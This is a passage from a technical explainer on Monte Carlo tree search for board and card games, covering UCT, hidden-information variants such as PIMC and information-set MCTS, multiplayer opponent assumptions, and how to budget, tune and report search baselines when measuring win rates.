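A one-step look-ahead player goes wrong in Dots and Boxes because it ignores the opponent's reply. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks further ahead. It can work without a heuristic because it judges moves by the results of simulated games, which it also uses to decide which moves to simulate next. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021), researchers introduced it in 2006 for computer Go.

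### The four steps

The top of the tree, or root, is the current position. Each branch is a move, and for each move the program stores how often it has tried it and the average result. One iteration has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, follow moves already in the tree, choosing among them with the formula below, until a position has a move that the program has never tried.
2. **Expansion.** Pick one of the untried moves at random and add the resulting position to the tree.
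3. **Simulation.** Play random moves from there to the end of the game. Some versions stop after a fixed number of moves and score the position with a heuristic.
4. **Back-propagation.** Go back up the path and update the number of visits and the average result of every move on it.

The usual selection formula is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. It gives each move *a* a score, and the program follows the move with the highest one:

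score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *K* × √(ln *N* / *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average result of move *a* so far, for the player whose turn it is. *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n*(*a*) is the number of those visits that tried move *a*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term favours moves that have done well, the second favours moves that the program has rarely tried, and the constant *K* sets the balance between them. When results run from 0 to 1, Świechowski and colleagues give √2 as the usual starting value for *K*, but the best value depends on the game.

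### Ten iterations by hand

Suppose a player has three legal moves, A, B and C. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and *K* is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The first three iterations try each move once: A wins, B loses and C draws. From then on, the formula decides:

| Iteration | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 1.55 | A | Loss |
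| 5 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.68 | C | Win |
| 6 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 1.65 | C | Loss |
| 7 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.27 | A | Win |
| 8 | 1.47 | 1.39 | 1.31 | A | Win |
| 9 | 1.47 | 1.44 | 1.33 | A | Loss |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.48 | 1.36 | B | Loss |

In iteration 7, for example, the root has had six visits. A has a win and a loss from two tries, so its score is 0.5 + √(ln 6 / 2) = 1.45. C has a win, a draw and a loss, so its average is also 0.5, but its second term is smaller because it has been tried three times. By iteration 10, B has the highest score even though its only game was a loss, because its second term has grown with each visit to the root.

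The search uses the same formula to choose the opponent's replies, but with the opponent's results. Suppose the opponent has two replies to A. Iteration 4 added the first reply and the player lost, and iteration 7 added the second and the player won. When iteration 8 reaches A, the opponent's average is 1 for the first reply and 0 for the second. Each reply has been tried once, so the search follows the first and adds a new position below it. Over many iterations, the search visits the opponent's good replies more often, so A's average shifts from its value against random play towards its value against good play.

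After ten iterations, A has five visits and an average of 0.6, C has three visits and an average of 0.5, and B has two visits and an average of 0. The program plays A. Most versions choose the move with the most visits. Some choose the move with the highest average, which is riskier because one or two lucky games can give a move a high average.

### Why it is the usual strong baseline

MCTS needs only a forward model, with no training or knowledge of strategy, so one program can play every game in a collection like TAG. This also makes it convenient for describing new games. *Valet* (Goadrich, Morenville and Piette, 2026) encodes 21 traditional card games for AI research and uses an MCTS player to report typical scores against random opponents.

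MCTS can also stop after any iteration and still have a move to play, so a tester can give it any time limit. The move may change with more time. If the search above had stopped after six iterations, it would have played C, because C had three visits at that point and A had two.

UCT finds the best move in a two-player game without hidden information if it has unlimited iterations. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, cite a proof that this can take impractically long in the worst case, and evidence that UCT tends to misjudge traps, positions where the opponent can force a win in a few moves. For example, if only one of the opponent's thirty replies wins, most early simulations miss it, and the move that leads into the trap keeps a good average score until the search has visited that reply many times.

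### Dice and hidden cards

MCTS needs only a small change to handle games with dice. In open-loop MCTS, each node stands for a sequence of moves instead of one exact position. Every iteration replays the sequence from the root with new dice rolls, so a node's average covers all the positions the sequence can lead to. *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS* (2026) uses this definition.

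Hidden cards make search harder, because the forward model needs every player's cards to play out a game. The simplest solution, determinization, is to deal the unseen cards at random, as TAG does when it builds an observation, and then search as if all the cards were face up.

A single guess at the hidden cards could be badly wrong, so perfect-information Monte Carlo (PIMC) makes several guesses and combines the results. *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) describes a version based on UCT. It might deal the hidden cards ten times, run 1,000 iterations in a separate tree for each deal, add up each move's visits across the ten trees, and play the move with the highest total. The bridge program GIB used a similar method, solving each sampled deal as if all the cards were visible, and played at the level of human experts.

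This works well for a decision the player must make immediately, but it causes problems with later decisions. In the earlier Love Letter position, playing a Guard and naming the Baron succeeds in about 2/11 of the sampled deals, which is the correct probability.

### Strategy fusion

Suppose a game uses one red card and one black card, and the dealer puts one of them face down. The player can stop and take 0.6 points or play on. A player who plays on must name the card's colour, and scores 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong.

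| First move | Value if the card is red | Value if the card is black | Average found by PIMC | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Play on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The search finds that the player can play on and score 1 in every deal, by saying "red" when the card is red and "black" when it is black. It therefore values playing on at 1 and chooses it. But the player cannot see the card and has to give the same answer in both cases, so playing on is worth only 0.5. This fault, called strategy fusion, occurs because the search lets the player act differently in situations that the player cannot tell apart. Sampling more deals does not help, because every deal contributes the same error.

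If the player had to name the colour on the first move, PIMC would make no mistake, because "red" would score 1 in half the deals and 0 in the rest, averaging 0.5. PIMC can also overvalue a move and still choose correctly. For example, if stopping scored only 0.4, playing on would be the right choice. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) point out in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* that strategy fusion causes an error only when a better alternative exists elsewhere in the tree.

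In Love Letter, strategy fusion makes the Priest look useless, because the opponent's card is already known in every sampled deal and a move that reveals it gains nothing. For the same reason, a Guard kept for the next turn looks almost certain to succeed, so the search tends to put off guessing. Cowling and colleagues cite the criticism that PIMC never plays a move to gain or conceal information.

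Long and colleagues describe another fault, called non-locality. Suppose an opponent in the red-and-black game has looked at the card and passed up a move that would have won immediately if it was red. The card must then be black, but a program that samples deals at random will still make it red in half of them. A position's value can depend on moves the opponent passed up earlier, and a search that starts from the current position ignores them.

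PIMC nevertheless plays some card games very well, and Long and colleagues studied why. They built artificial games, eight moves long, in which they could control how quickly hidden information came out and how much the last moves mattered. They then played PIMC against a near-optimal player. PIMC did worst when the last move often decided the winner, probably because it treated early moves as unimportant and assumed it would make the right choice later. In trick-taking games like bridge, every card played reveals information, so the number of possible deals shrinks quickly, whereas poker players' hands stay hidden until the end.

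They also estimated how many points PIMC's mistakes lose in Skat, a three-player trick-taking game. About 15% of games are still undecided with three tricks left, and in a sample of 3,000 of these, the mistakes lost an average of 0.42 tournament points. That is 0.063 points per deal, or about 11 points over a 180-deal tournament, where luck alone produces a standard deviation of 778. The estimate covers only the last three tricks because the researchers could not solve the full game.

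### One tree for all the possible deals

Information-set MCTS, which Cowling and colleagues introduced, avoids the red-and-black mistake by building one tree for all the possible deals. Each node represents what the player knows, not a particular deal. At the start of every iteration, the search deals the hidden cards again. It then follows only moves that are legal in that deal and adds the result to the shared tree.

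In the red-and-black game, an iteration in which the player says "red" scores 1 when the sampled card is red and 0 when it is black, and both results count towards the same branch. The averages for "red" and "black" both settle near 0.5. Playing on is therefore worth about 0.5, so the search correctly stops and takes 0.6.

An opponent's legal moves depend on its cards, so some branches are available only in certain deals. Suppose a position has had 500 visits, but one reply was legal in only five of them and the search tried it every time. With *K* = 1, the ordinary formula adds a bonus of √(ln 500 / 5) = 1.11 to the reply's average, the same as if the reply had always been legal and the search had passed it over 495 times. Cowling and colleagues replace *N*, the position's visit count, with the number of visits in which the move was available. This lowers the bonus to √(ln 5 / 5) = 0.57,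 so rare moves no longer take up too many iterations.

Strategy fusion can return when the opponent's moves are hidden. If an opponent moves an unidentified piece, as in Stratego, a tree with a separate branch for each possible piece lets the player respond differently to moves that look identical. Merging those branches prevents this but makes the simulated opponent choose among the hidden moves at random. Cowling and colleagues' third version therefore keeps a separate tree for each player, containing only what that player can see.

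*Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation* is a Stratego-like board game in which the two sides, Dark and Light, have different pieces and goals. With 10,000 iterations per move, all three versions of information-set MCTS beat determinized UCT by a large margin when playing Dark. On the Light side, the version with a separate tree for each player led by about 4.4 percentage points. The differences among the three versions were not significant. Information-set MCTS also won in a four-in-a-row game with invisible pieces, but it only matched determinized UCT in the Chinese card game Dou Di Zhu.

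Part of the improvement may come from searching deeper. In the *Lord of the Rings* game, a single tree of 10,000 iterations for one sampled deal reached an average depth of 8.6 moves, while 40 trees of 250 iterations reached 4.1. One fight can take five moves, so the smaller trees often ended before the fight was over.

Cowling and colleagues' information-set MCTS sampled every possible deal with equal probability, so it did not use the opponent's earlier moves to judge which deals were more likely. They argue that this matters little in the games they tested. In a simplified Dou Di Zhu, even a perfect model of the opponent improved play only slightly. They note that such inferences are essential in poker, and that MCTS often fails to find equilibrium strategies in games with hidden information.

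Some researchers still use determinized MCTS, the older method, because it is simpler. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) uses it so that the same code can handle games with and without hidden cards, although it calls information-set MCTS the more natural choice.

### What the search assumes about the other players

In a two-player game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the search can use one number for both. With three or more players, it also needs an assumption about the others. In their 2021 study of TAG games, Goodman and colleagues tested the MaxN and Paranoid assumptions described earlier, along with a third:

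- **MaxN:** Everyone plays for themselves, so the tree stores an average for every player, and the formula uses the average of whoever is moving.
- **Paranoid:** Everyone else is against the searching player, so on their turns the search favours the moves that are worst for that player.
- **Random:** The tree contains only the searching player's moves, and the others move at random.

The assumption can change the move. Suppose Ann is playing Ben and Cleo, and it is her last turn. She can hold her position, offer Ben a trade or attack Cleo. Ben then makes one final choice, and dice settle the game. These are the players' chances of winning after each choice:

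| Ann's move | Ben's reply | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Build | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Hold | Wait | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Trade | Accept | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Trade | Refuse | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Attack | Ignore it | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Attack | Strike Ann | 10% | 60% | 30% |

Under MaxN, Ben accepts the trade because it raises his chances from 30% to 45%, and he strikes if Ann attacks. Holding is then worth 35% to Ann, trading 45% and attacking 10%, so she should trade. Under Paranoid, Ben refuses the trade even though this hurts him. Trading is then worth only 15% to Ann and the other two values stay the same, so she should hold. If Ben moves at random, holding is worth 35%, trading 30% and attacking 45%, so she should attack.

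If Ben is trying to win, the MaxN calculation is correct and Ann should trade. If she attacks because the search assumed a random opponent, she wins only 10% of the time.

The search with the most accurate assumption about its opponents does not always play best. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) compared several searches on eight three- and four-player games. The searches scored positions with a trained network and did not use MCTS. Every opponent was a MaxN player, so MaxN's assumption about them was accurate. A win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, so an even share of wins among four players averages −0.5. In a four-player version of Othello, MaxN averaged −0.48 and Paranoid −0.81. In Blokus, Paranoid did better, averaging −0.37 against MaxN's −0.47, probably because assuming that every opponent is hostile lets it skip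 more moves and look further ahead.

Cohen-Solal also tested best-reply search, in which only the opponent with the most damaging reply moves between the searching player's turns. This saves a lot of computation but creates positions the rules do not allow. A corrected version, in which the other opponents make plausible moves without a full search, did better on average.

A program can also use a model of one particular opponent. Goodman and Lucas (2020) tested this in a simple two-sided war game in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* They found that when the opponent was unknown and computing time was short, MCTS did best by searching the opponent's moves within its search tree, which required no extra calls to the forward model in their set-up.

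### Search with trained networks

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a neural network to guide MCTS. The network replaces the random simulation with an estimate of who is winning. It also gives each move *a* a probability *P*(*a*), which changes the selection formula:

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

The constant *c* has the same role as *K*. A move the network rates poorly gets few visits unless its results are good, so the search can spend more time on promising moves. The network first has to be trained through self-play, so a tester with a new game will usually start with plain MCTS.

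Cohen-Solal's experiments show how much training can improve play. Plain MCTS finished last among the four methods on six of the eight games, and it lost almost every match in four-player Othello. It came first on the other two games, probably because the trained networks were poor there. Each network took ten days to train. Cohen-Solal recommends plain MCTS when training is impossible or fails.

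Searching with a neural network takes a lot of computation when cards are hidden. PIMC with five sampled deals and 16 simulations per deal requires 5 × 16 = 80 network evaluations per move. Information-set MCTS changes the deal in every simulation, so it needs a new evaluation at every position along the path, and the number of evaluations grows with the depth of the tree. *MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) keeps five sampled deals for the whole search, builds one tree, and averages the network's estimates over the deals at each new position.

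They compared their method with a PIMC version of AlphaZero against the same six opponents. The win rate rose from 59% to 88% in Phantom Go, where players cannot see each other's stones, and from 68% to 82% in Dark Hex. In both games, a second network chose the five most plausible of 50 sampled positions. With randomly chosen samples, the program won only 61% in Dark Hex, less than the PIMC version, so a single tree does not guarantee an improvement if the samples are poor.

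Other programs search over public belief states instead of sampling. A public belief state is everything all the players have seen, plus the probability of each hand each player could hold. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of a three-card poker game. Suppose the cards are a Jack, a Queen and a King, each player gets one, and everyone knows the first player's strategy: always bet with the King, always check with the Queen, and check two times in three with the Jack. If the first player checks, they have a 40% chance of holding the Jack and a 60% chance of holding the Queen. The second player holds one of the other two cards, so they have a 30% chance of holding the Jack, 20% the Queen and 50% the King. The search treats the check and these two sets of probabilities as one position that both players can see.

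This removes the cause of strategy fusion, because the search chooses a strategy for every hand a player could hold instead of assuming one deal. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* explains that the network must then estimate a value for each possible hand rather than one value for the whole position. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduced ReBeL, a program of this kind, and proved that it approximates a Nash equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Student of Games* (2021) uses one learning and search method for games with and without hidden information.

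These methods have to list the possible hands, which is easy in Texas hold'em, where a player has one of 1,326 pairs of cards. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) estimates that a battle in the digital card game Legends of Code and Magic starts with about 2¹⁰¹ possible hidden states, far too many to list, so it goes back to determinization and uses trained networks to guide the search.

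## What a win rate against a search opponent depends on

Two MCTS programs can play at very different levels. The search player in Zhang and colleagues' arena finished ahead of 83% of its opponents in one strategy game and ahead of none in another. Readers can judge a win over a search opponent only if the tester reports how long the opponent searched, which version it was, how it was tuned and which cards it could see.

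### Three ways to limit a search

A tester can give a search player a fixed time per move, a fixed number of iterations or a fixed number of forward-model calls. A time limit is the easiest to set but the hardest to reproduce, because the amount of search that fits in it depends on the computer and the game's code. Gaina and colleagues measured the speed of TAG's main functions to the nearest power of ten. TAG can list the legal moves about 100,000 times a second in Love Letter and about 10,000 times a second in Uno. A simulation of ten random moves has to list the legal moves ten times and make ten forward-model calls, which are faster. At these speeds, a search with 50 milliseconds per decision could run roughly 450 simulations in Love Letter but only about 50 in Uno.

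Different software also runs the same game at different speeds. *Ludii* (2019) compares three general game-playing systems by how many random games each can finish per second, since this speed limits how much MCTS can search. One of them, RBG, has both an interpreter and a compiler, so even one system can run the same search at two speeds. The tests in *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* ran on several machines, but all matches of the same game used the same hardware, so the results are comparable within a game, though not necessarily between games.

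Counting iterations instead of time makes a search budget independent of hardware, but iterations vary in length. An iteration that plays a random game to the end needs far more forward-model calls than one that stops after ten moves. Two searches with the same number of iterations can also take different amounts of time. Godlewski and Sawicki (2021), in *Optimisation of MCTS Player for The Lord of the Rings*, tested search players on a cooperative card game. With a budget of 40 simulations, MCTS took considerably longer than a flat search, which tries each move equally often and builds no tree below it.

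Forward-model calls are the fairest count when two searches use the model differently, for example when one plays random simulations and the other scores each new position with a heuristic. But they leave out the computation needed for the heuristic, which can be most of the work if it is a neural network. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the new positions that the search adds to its tree, because the network runs once for each.

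### When more search stops helping

More search usually makes MCTS stronger, up to a point. Fujita (2024), in *AlphaViT*, gave plain MCTS between 10 and 6,400 simulations per move in Connect 4 and rated each version against the same set of opponents. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 76%. The last column follows from the ratings, since the versions did not play each other:

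| Simulations per move | Elo rating | Expected score against a quarter as many simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1048 | – |
| 100 | 1317 | – |
| 400 | 1510 | 75% |
| 1,600 | 1677 | 72% |
| 6,400 | 1708 | 55% |

Fujita describes a rapid rise up to about 400 simulations and diminishing returns after that, and uses the versions with 100 and 400 simulations as baselines. But the step from 400 to 1,600 added nearly as much as the step from 100 to 400. The gains flatten only after 1,600, where the margins of error, about 50 points either way, are too wide to distinguish a small improvement from none. By these ratings, an agent that scores 60% against the 400-simulation baseline would score only about 36% against the version with 1,600.

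The number of simulations at which gains flatten depends on the game. In Godlewski and Sawicki's card game, the win rate stopped rising at about 40 simulations. In Gomoku on a 9 × 9 board, Fujita's version with 400 simulations had a slightly lower rating than the one with 100 (1161 against 1229, with overlapping margins of error), while on a 6 × 6 board it was 300 points ahead. The larger board has 81 possible first moves, so 400 simulations allow only about five tries for each. Fujita's program adds the replies to a position to the tree only on the position's fifth visit, so it would barely have begun to consider those replies.

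The same results show that which baseline is stronger depends on the game. Fujita also tested a minimax player, which looks three moves ahead, assumes that both sides play their best and scores the positions it reaches with handwritten rules. It was more than 200 points stronger than both MCTS players in 9 × 9 Gomoku but more than 250 points weaker than both in Connect 4.

A search whose gains have flattened may still be far from perfect play. Fujita cites a Connect 4 test in which MCTS with 10,000 random simulations won 19.8% of its games against an alpha-beta search eight moves deep. Alpha-beta is a faster form of minimax that skips moves that cannot affect its choice. The test comes from *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022), which describes its alpha-beta players as near-perfect and says they win every game they start. If the players took turns starting, MCTS could have won at most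 about half its games, so 19.8% is closer to the best possible result than it sounds, though still well short of it.

### Versions, heuristics and tuning

The MCTS player in the first version of TAG left out the random simulations that MCTS normally includes, because Gaina and colleagues found in early tests that it did better without them. Instead, it scored each new position immediately with the game's heuristic, so it depended on the heuristic much as a one-step look-ahead player does, though it searched further ahead. It also stored a full game state at each position in its tree. Since TAG reshuffles the hidden cards when it builds the observation, the player seems to have planned around a single random deal.

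Dropping simulations seems to help MCTS when the heuristic is good and to hurt it badly when there is none. *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games* (2024) compared 60 versions of MCTS on 1,494 games in Ludii, combining four selection formulas, three exploration constants and five kinds of simulation. Every agent had one second per move on four processor cores. Versions that stopped their simulations after zero or four moves reliably did badly, but they had no heuristic to judge the position where they stopped, whereas every TAG game comes with one. The Ludii results are incomplete because there was only enough computing time for about 10% of the planned match-ups.

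Simulations can also use better moves than random ones. When Godlewski and Sawicki replaced the random moves with handwritten expert rules, the flat search won 10 to 15 percentage points more often and took no longer. Using the rules for some of the actual decisions helped even more. At medium difficulty, a player that used MCTS for all three main kinds of decision won 80.2% of games. Another player that could also be called MCTS, but used it only to choose which cards to buy and left the rest to the rules, won 97.1%.

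The exploration constant, *K* in the UCT formula, has a large effect in some games. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information* (2026) varied it for a version of MCTS that played against expectiminimax, a minimax search that averages over dice rolls and other random events. Each search lasted ten seconds. A score of −100 means that MCTS lost every game and +100 that it won every game, with margins of error of up to 4 points:

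| *K* | Azul | Backgammon | Can't Stop | Kingdomino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2 (1.41) | −78 | −26 | −13 | −5 |
| √2/4 (0.35) | −57 | −26 | −2 | −9 |
| √2/16 (0.09) | +6 | −20 | +5 | −8 |
| √2/32 (0.04) | +20 | −20 | +2 | −10 |

If no games were drawn, MCTS won about 11% of its Azul games with the exploration constant at its usual starting value of √2, and 60% with the smallest value tested. Changing the constant therefore reversed the conclusion about which search is better at Azul. The score was still rising at the smallest value, so an even smaller one might do better. The constant made little difference in Kingdomino, and in Backgammon MCTS did worse than its opponent at every value tested.

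The exploration constant alone may not be enough to compare search opponents, because papers write the formula differently. Fujita reports a value of 0.5, but counts a loss as −1 instead of 0 and puts an extra factor of 2 under the square root. Converting results from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1 halves the differences between averages, so the exploration term must be halved too. The equivalent value of *K* is therefore 0.5 × √2 / 2, or about 0.35. Godlewski and Sawicki's formula has a *K* of √2, four times as large.

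Another setting is tree reuse, which means keeping the relevant part of the tree after each move instead of starting again. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* reuses the tree for both of its players. Savary–Kerneïs (2026), in *Game-Specific vs. Generalized MCTS Approaches*, turned reuse off for every agent, accepting some loss of strength to make the results easier to interpret. Although both studies used Ludii, their baselines differ in this setting.

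No one has a reliable way to choose the best version of MCTS for a new game without playing it. Savary–Kerneïs tested 24 changes to a standard MCTS player, one at a time, across 778 games, with 100 matches per comparison and limits of 0.2 to 2 seconds per move. Models trained on features of the games, such as the size and shape of the board, predicted broad trends. But when Savary–Kerneïs trained a model to name the best agent for each game in an earlier Ludii dataset, it was right only about 28% of the time.

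A tester who wants a strong baseline has to try several versions of it. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* treats this as allocating a limited number of trial games, and gives more of them to the agents whose ranking is still uncertain. Tuning should use different games from the final test, just as a developer should replay the best of 20 versions on new seeds, because the top score can be partly due to luck.

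Researchers have an incentive to tune their own agent carefully and leave the baseline at its default settings. In Azul, using the default settings would have cut the opponent's win rate from 60% to 11%. Goodman and colleagues tuned MCTS separately for each game in their study of luck, whereas Balla and colleagues did not tune the tree-search player they tested their agents against. A win over an untuned player supports a weaker claim.

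### Searching with and without the hidden cards

In a game with hidden cards, the tester also has to decide which cards the search player can see. TAG's 2020 documentation lists a setting called PARTIAL_OBSERVABLE, and the printed example sets it to false. If false gives agents the full state, as the name suggests, the search player would know its opponent's hand instead of having to guess it. Memory also affects the win rate, and Balla and colleagues noted that their tree-search player had perfect memory.

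Kelidari and colleagues measured the effect of hidden cards on search in Gin Rummy. Each player tries to arrange ten cards in runs and sets, and the total value of the cards left over is called deadwood. Players draw and discard one card each turn. A player with ten points of deadwood or fewer may knock, which ends the hand, and score the difference between the two players' deadwood. If the opponent has no more deadwood than the player who knocked, the opponent scores instead. A player with no deadwood can declare gin and earn a bonus.

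The researchers wrote a fixed rule-based gin rummy player, the expert, and measured every other player against it. The expert checks every possible arrangement of its hand to find the one with the least deadwood. It picks up the face-up card only if that lowers its deadwood, discards the card that leaves the least, and knocks as soon as the rules allow. It ignores what the opponent might hold. It won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 70.2% against the champion, the researchers' previous best self-play agent. When they made it hold out for gin instead of knocking, its win rate against the champion fell to 15%.

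Kelidari and colleagues tested two versions of MCTS with the same budgets. The fair version deals the unseen cards again at random before each simulation, while the other reads the opponent's real hand and the order of the deck. These were the win rates against the expert:

| Player | Simulations per move | Win rate against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | – | at most 0.5% |
| Fair search | 10 | 10% |
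| Fair search | 30 | 17% |
| Fair search | 60 | 21% |
| Fair search | 120 | 26% |
| Champion from earlier self-play | – | about 30% |
| Best trained agent | – | 34.2% |
| Search that reads the hidden cards | 10 | 41% |
| Search that reads the hidden cards | 120 | 85% |

At 120 simulations, a search that could read the hidden cards won 85% of its games against the expert, compared with 26% for a fair search that could not. A paper that reports a result against "MCTS" in a card game without saying which kind it used therefore omits a difference larger than the one between the random player and the best trained agent.

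The trained agents also won 66% to 69% of their games against the fair search when the search had 60 simulations, roughly what one would expect from their separate results against the expert.

Kelidari and colleagues attribute the fair search's weakness to strategy fusion. This explanation is not fully convincing, because they describe their search as using an information-set tree, which Cowling and colleagues designed to avoid that error in a player's own decisions. The small budget may matter as much. Cowling and colleagues used 10,000 iterations per move, and the fair search was still improving at 120. It gained about 4.5 points each time its budget doubled. If that continued, which nobody has tested, it would match the expert at about 5,000 simulations, which would take one and a half to three minutes per move.

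The gap between the two searches also overstates the value of knowing the cards, since a search that sees them avoids strategy fusion as well as uncertainty. The researchers tried a more direct test by training an agent that could see the opponent's hand. It won 24.7% of its games against the expert, compared with 25.5% for an otherwise identical agent that could not, averaged over four training runs each. The agent did not learn to use the information that had helped a search program.

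No agent trained against the expert or learned from its games, but the researchers regularly tested agents against it and kept the version of each that won most, because agents often got worse late in training. In nine runs with frequent tests, the best version's win rate was on average 2.5 percentage points higher than the last version's. The researchers then retested the best agent over 2,000 games, which gave the 34.2% (±2.1 points). They acknowledge that this figure is still optimistic because the agent was the best of many candidates. A version chosen for its results against one expert may also do less well against an equally strong opponent that plays differently.

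More than a hundred training runs tested what made the agents stronger. The biggest single improvement came from TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each training step can change the policy. Training with it gave a 22.5% win rate against the expert, compared with 15.0% for the more common PPO. It also helped to reward early knocking, make the opponents gradually harder, start from an earlier strong agent and keep the best version. Larger or differently designed networks made no measurable difference.

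Kelidari and colleagues repeated the method in Leduc hold'em, where they could calculate a nearly optimal opponent. A simple self-play agent averaged −0.085 points per game against it, close to the 0 that an equally strong player would average, while a random player averaged about −0.78. In Gin Rummy, the expert opponent only follows a good set of rules, so a 34% win rate against it doesn't show how far an agent is from perfect play.

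### Whether training should count as thinking time

Kelidari and colleagues' trained agent chooses a move in 0.0003 seconds. The fair search takes 1 to 2 seconds with 60 simulations, and a language model they tried as an opponent took 9 to 27 seconds. The trained agent beats the search using less than a thousandth of the search's time per move. But a full training run for a network of the same basic type took about four hours, enough time for the search to choose 7,200 to 14,400 moves.

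One argument for counting training is that it does some of the computation for each move in advance. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports that, for AlphaZero agents playing Hex, computation during training can replace computation during play, and vice versa, according to a simple relationship. Search during play has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare for every position that could arise. In *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning*, a trained Connect 4 agent won 49% of its games overall without search and 66.3% with a search of 1,000 iterations per move. If the two kinds of computation are interchangeable, a match that gives both players one second per move is not equal when one of them has also trained for ten days, as Cohen-Solal's networks did.

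The main argument against counting training is that an agent trains only once. If each player makes 15 decisions per game of Gin Rummy, the search has to make 30,000 decisions in a 2,000-game test. At 1 to 2 seconds each, that takes 8 to 17 hours, which is more than the four hours of training. Anyone who wants to play against the agent will also care about how long it takes to move rather than how long it trained.

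Deciding what to include in the total is also hard. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) leaves out the computation used to update the network, because generating the self-play games takes much more. Kelidari and colleagues' best agent started from earlier agents, and its training method came out of more than a hundred runs, so four hours is far below the full total. A handwritten heuristic takes a person's time rather than computation. A language model's training took an enormous amount of computation, but almost none of it was for Gin Rummy.

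A tester can leave out training computation when comparing how strong finished players are at a given speed, but must count all of it, including failed runs, when comparing which method produces the stronger player from a fixed amount of computation. Kelidari and colleagues make this distinction in their comparison of TRPO and PPO. They trained both algorithms for the same number of steps, but each TRPO step takes longer, so the two had equal experience but not equal computation when TRPO won.

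Researchers can sometimes separate the effect of the search from that of the network. Oren and colleagues compared several search methods for 9 × 9 Go and chess by giving all of them the same trained network and varying the search budget, so any difference had to come from the search. In another experiment, each method trained its own network, so the results also reflected how well each method learned.

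Equal time per move is a poor rule for matches against language models. In the 9 to 27 seconds that the language model needed, the Gin Rummy search could run roughly 270 to 1,600 simulations instead of 60, which would make it a different opponent. Average time per move can also mislead because it can vary with the opponent. In *An Evolutionary Framework for Connect-4 as Test-Bed for Comparison of Advanced Minimax* (2024), a minimax player averaged 3.4 seconds per move against a strong MCTS player and 4.3 seconds against a weaker trained agent. This may be because games against stronger opponents last longer, and late positions have fewer moves to examine.

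### A report that others can repeat

Suppose a team trains an agent for two-player Sushi Go, in which players take a card and pass the rest of their hand to the opponent, and reports that it beat MCTS 58% of the time. Another team could repeat the test if the report also included details like these, which are invented for illustration:

- The agents played 1,000 deals in a named version of TAG. They played each deal twice, with the seats exchanged, and each draw counted as half a win.
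- MCTS had 2,000 iterations per move, which took an average of 0.2 seconds on one core of a named processor.
- It used UCT with *K* = 0.35 and results between 0 and 1. Each simulation made ten random moves and then applied the game's standard heuristic. The search started a new tree every turn and played the most-visited move.
- It dealt the unseen cards again before every iteration and built one tree for all the deals. It remembered the hands it had passed on.
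- The team tried six values of *K* with 500 games each, using different deals from the final test.
- The agent took 0.001 seconds per move. It trained for 12 hours on a named graphics card and was the best of five runs, which the team compared using a different opponent.
- MCTS won 95% of its games against a random player and 62% against a copy of itself with a quarter of the iterations.

With three or more players, the report should also say what the search assumed about the others, such as MaxN or Paranoid.

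In this example, a score of 58% over 2,000 games shows that the agent is stronger than this search player with 2,000 iterations, but not that it is stronger than MCTS in general. Based on the last item in the list, if another fourfold increase in iterations helped the search player as much as the previous one, the agent would score only about 46% against it.

A team can check how much a win rate depends on the opponent's search budget by repeating the match at several budgets. *Multiplayer AlphaZero* (2019) did this in a three-player connect-three game and ran the same tests with an ordinary MCTS player. With 50 simulations per move, the trained agent tied or beat its opponents as their budgets grew, and it usually did better than ordinary MCTS with the same number of simulations. But each result came from only six games, too few to measure a difference.

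A win is stronger evidence of skill if the opponent had an advantage. An agent that beats a well-tuned search that reads the hidden cards must be very good, while a win over a fair search with 60 simulations may show little, as the Gin Rummy results suggest. We learn almost nothing about an agent's skill when it loses to a search that reads the cards, but a loss to a fair search with ten simulations points to a serious weakness. If the agent loses to a fair search with a large budget, planning during the game finds better moves than the agent learned to play, so adding search to the agent is an obvious next step.

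An even score can be the most informative result, because the team can then describe the agent by the number of MCTS iterations that matches it. But the team first needs to check that extra iterations make MCTS stronger in that game. If MCTS with 8,000 iterations scores only 51% against MCTS with 2,000, an agent that is level with one will probably be nearly level with the other. The search may have stopped improving, or luck may be hiding the difference, and in either case the number of iterations would be a poor measure of the agent's strength.

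## From win rates to rankings across opponents and games

An agent that plays several opponents has a separate win rate against each. Testers usually combine these into one rating per agent, which makes it possible to rank agents that never played each other or that played different numbers of games.

### Turning win rates into ratings

The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent *i* a positive strength γᵢ and predicts how often it beats agent *j*:

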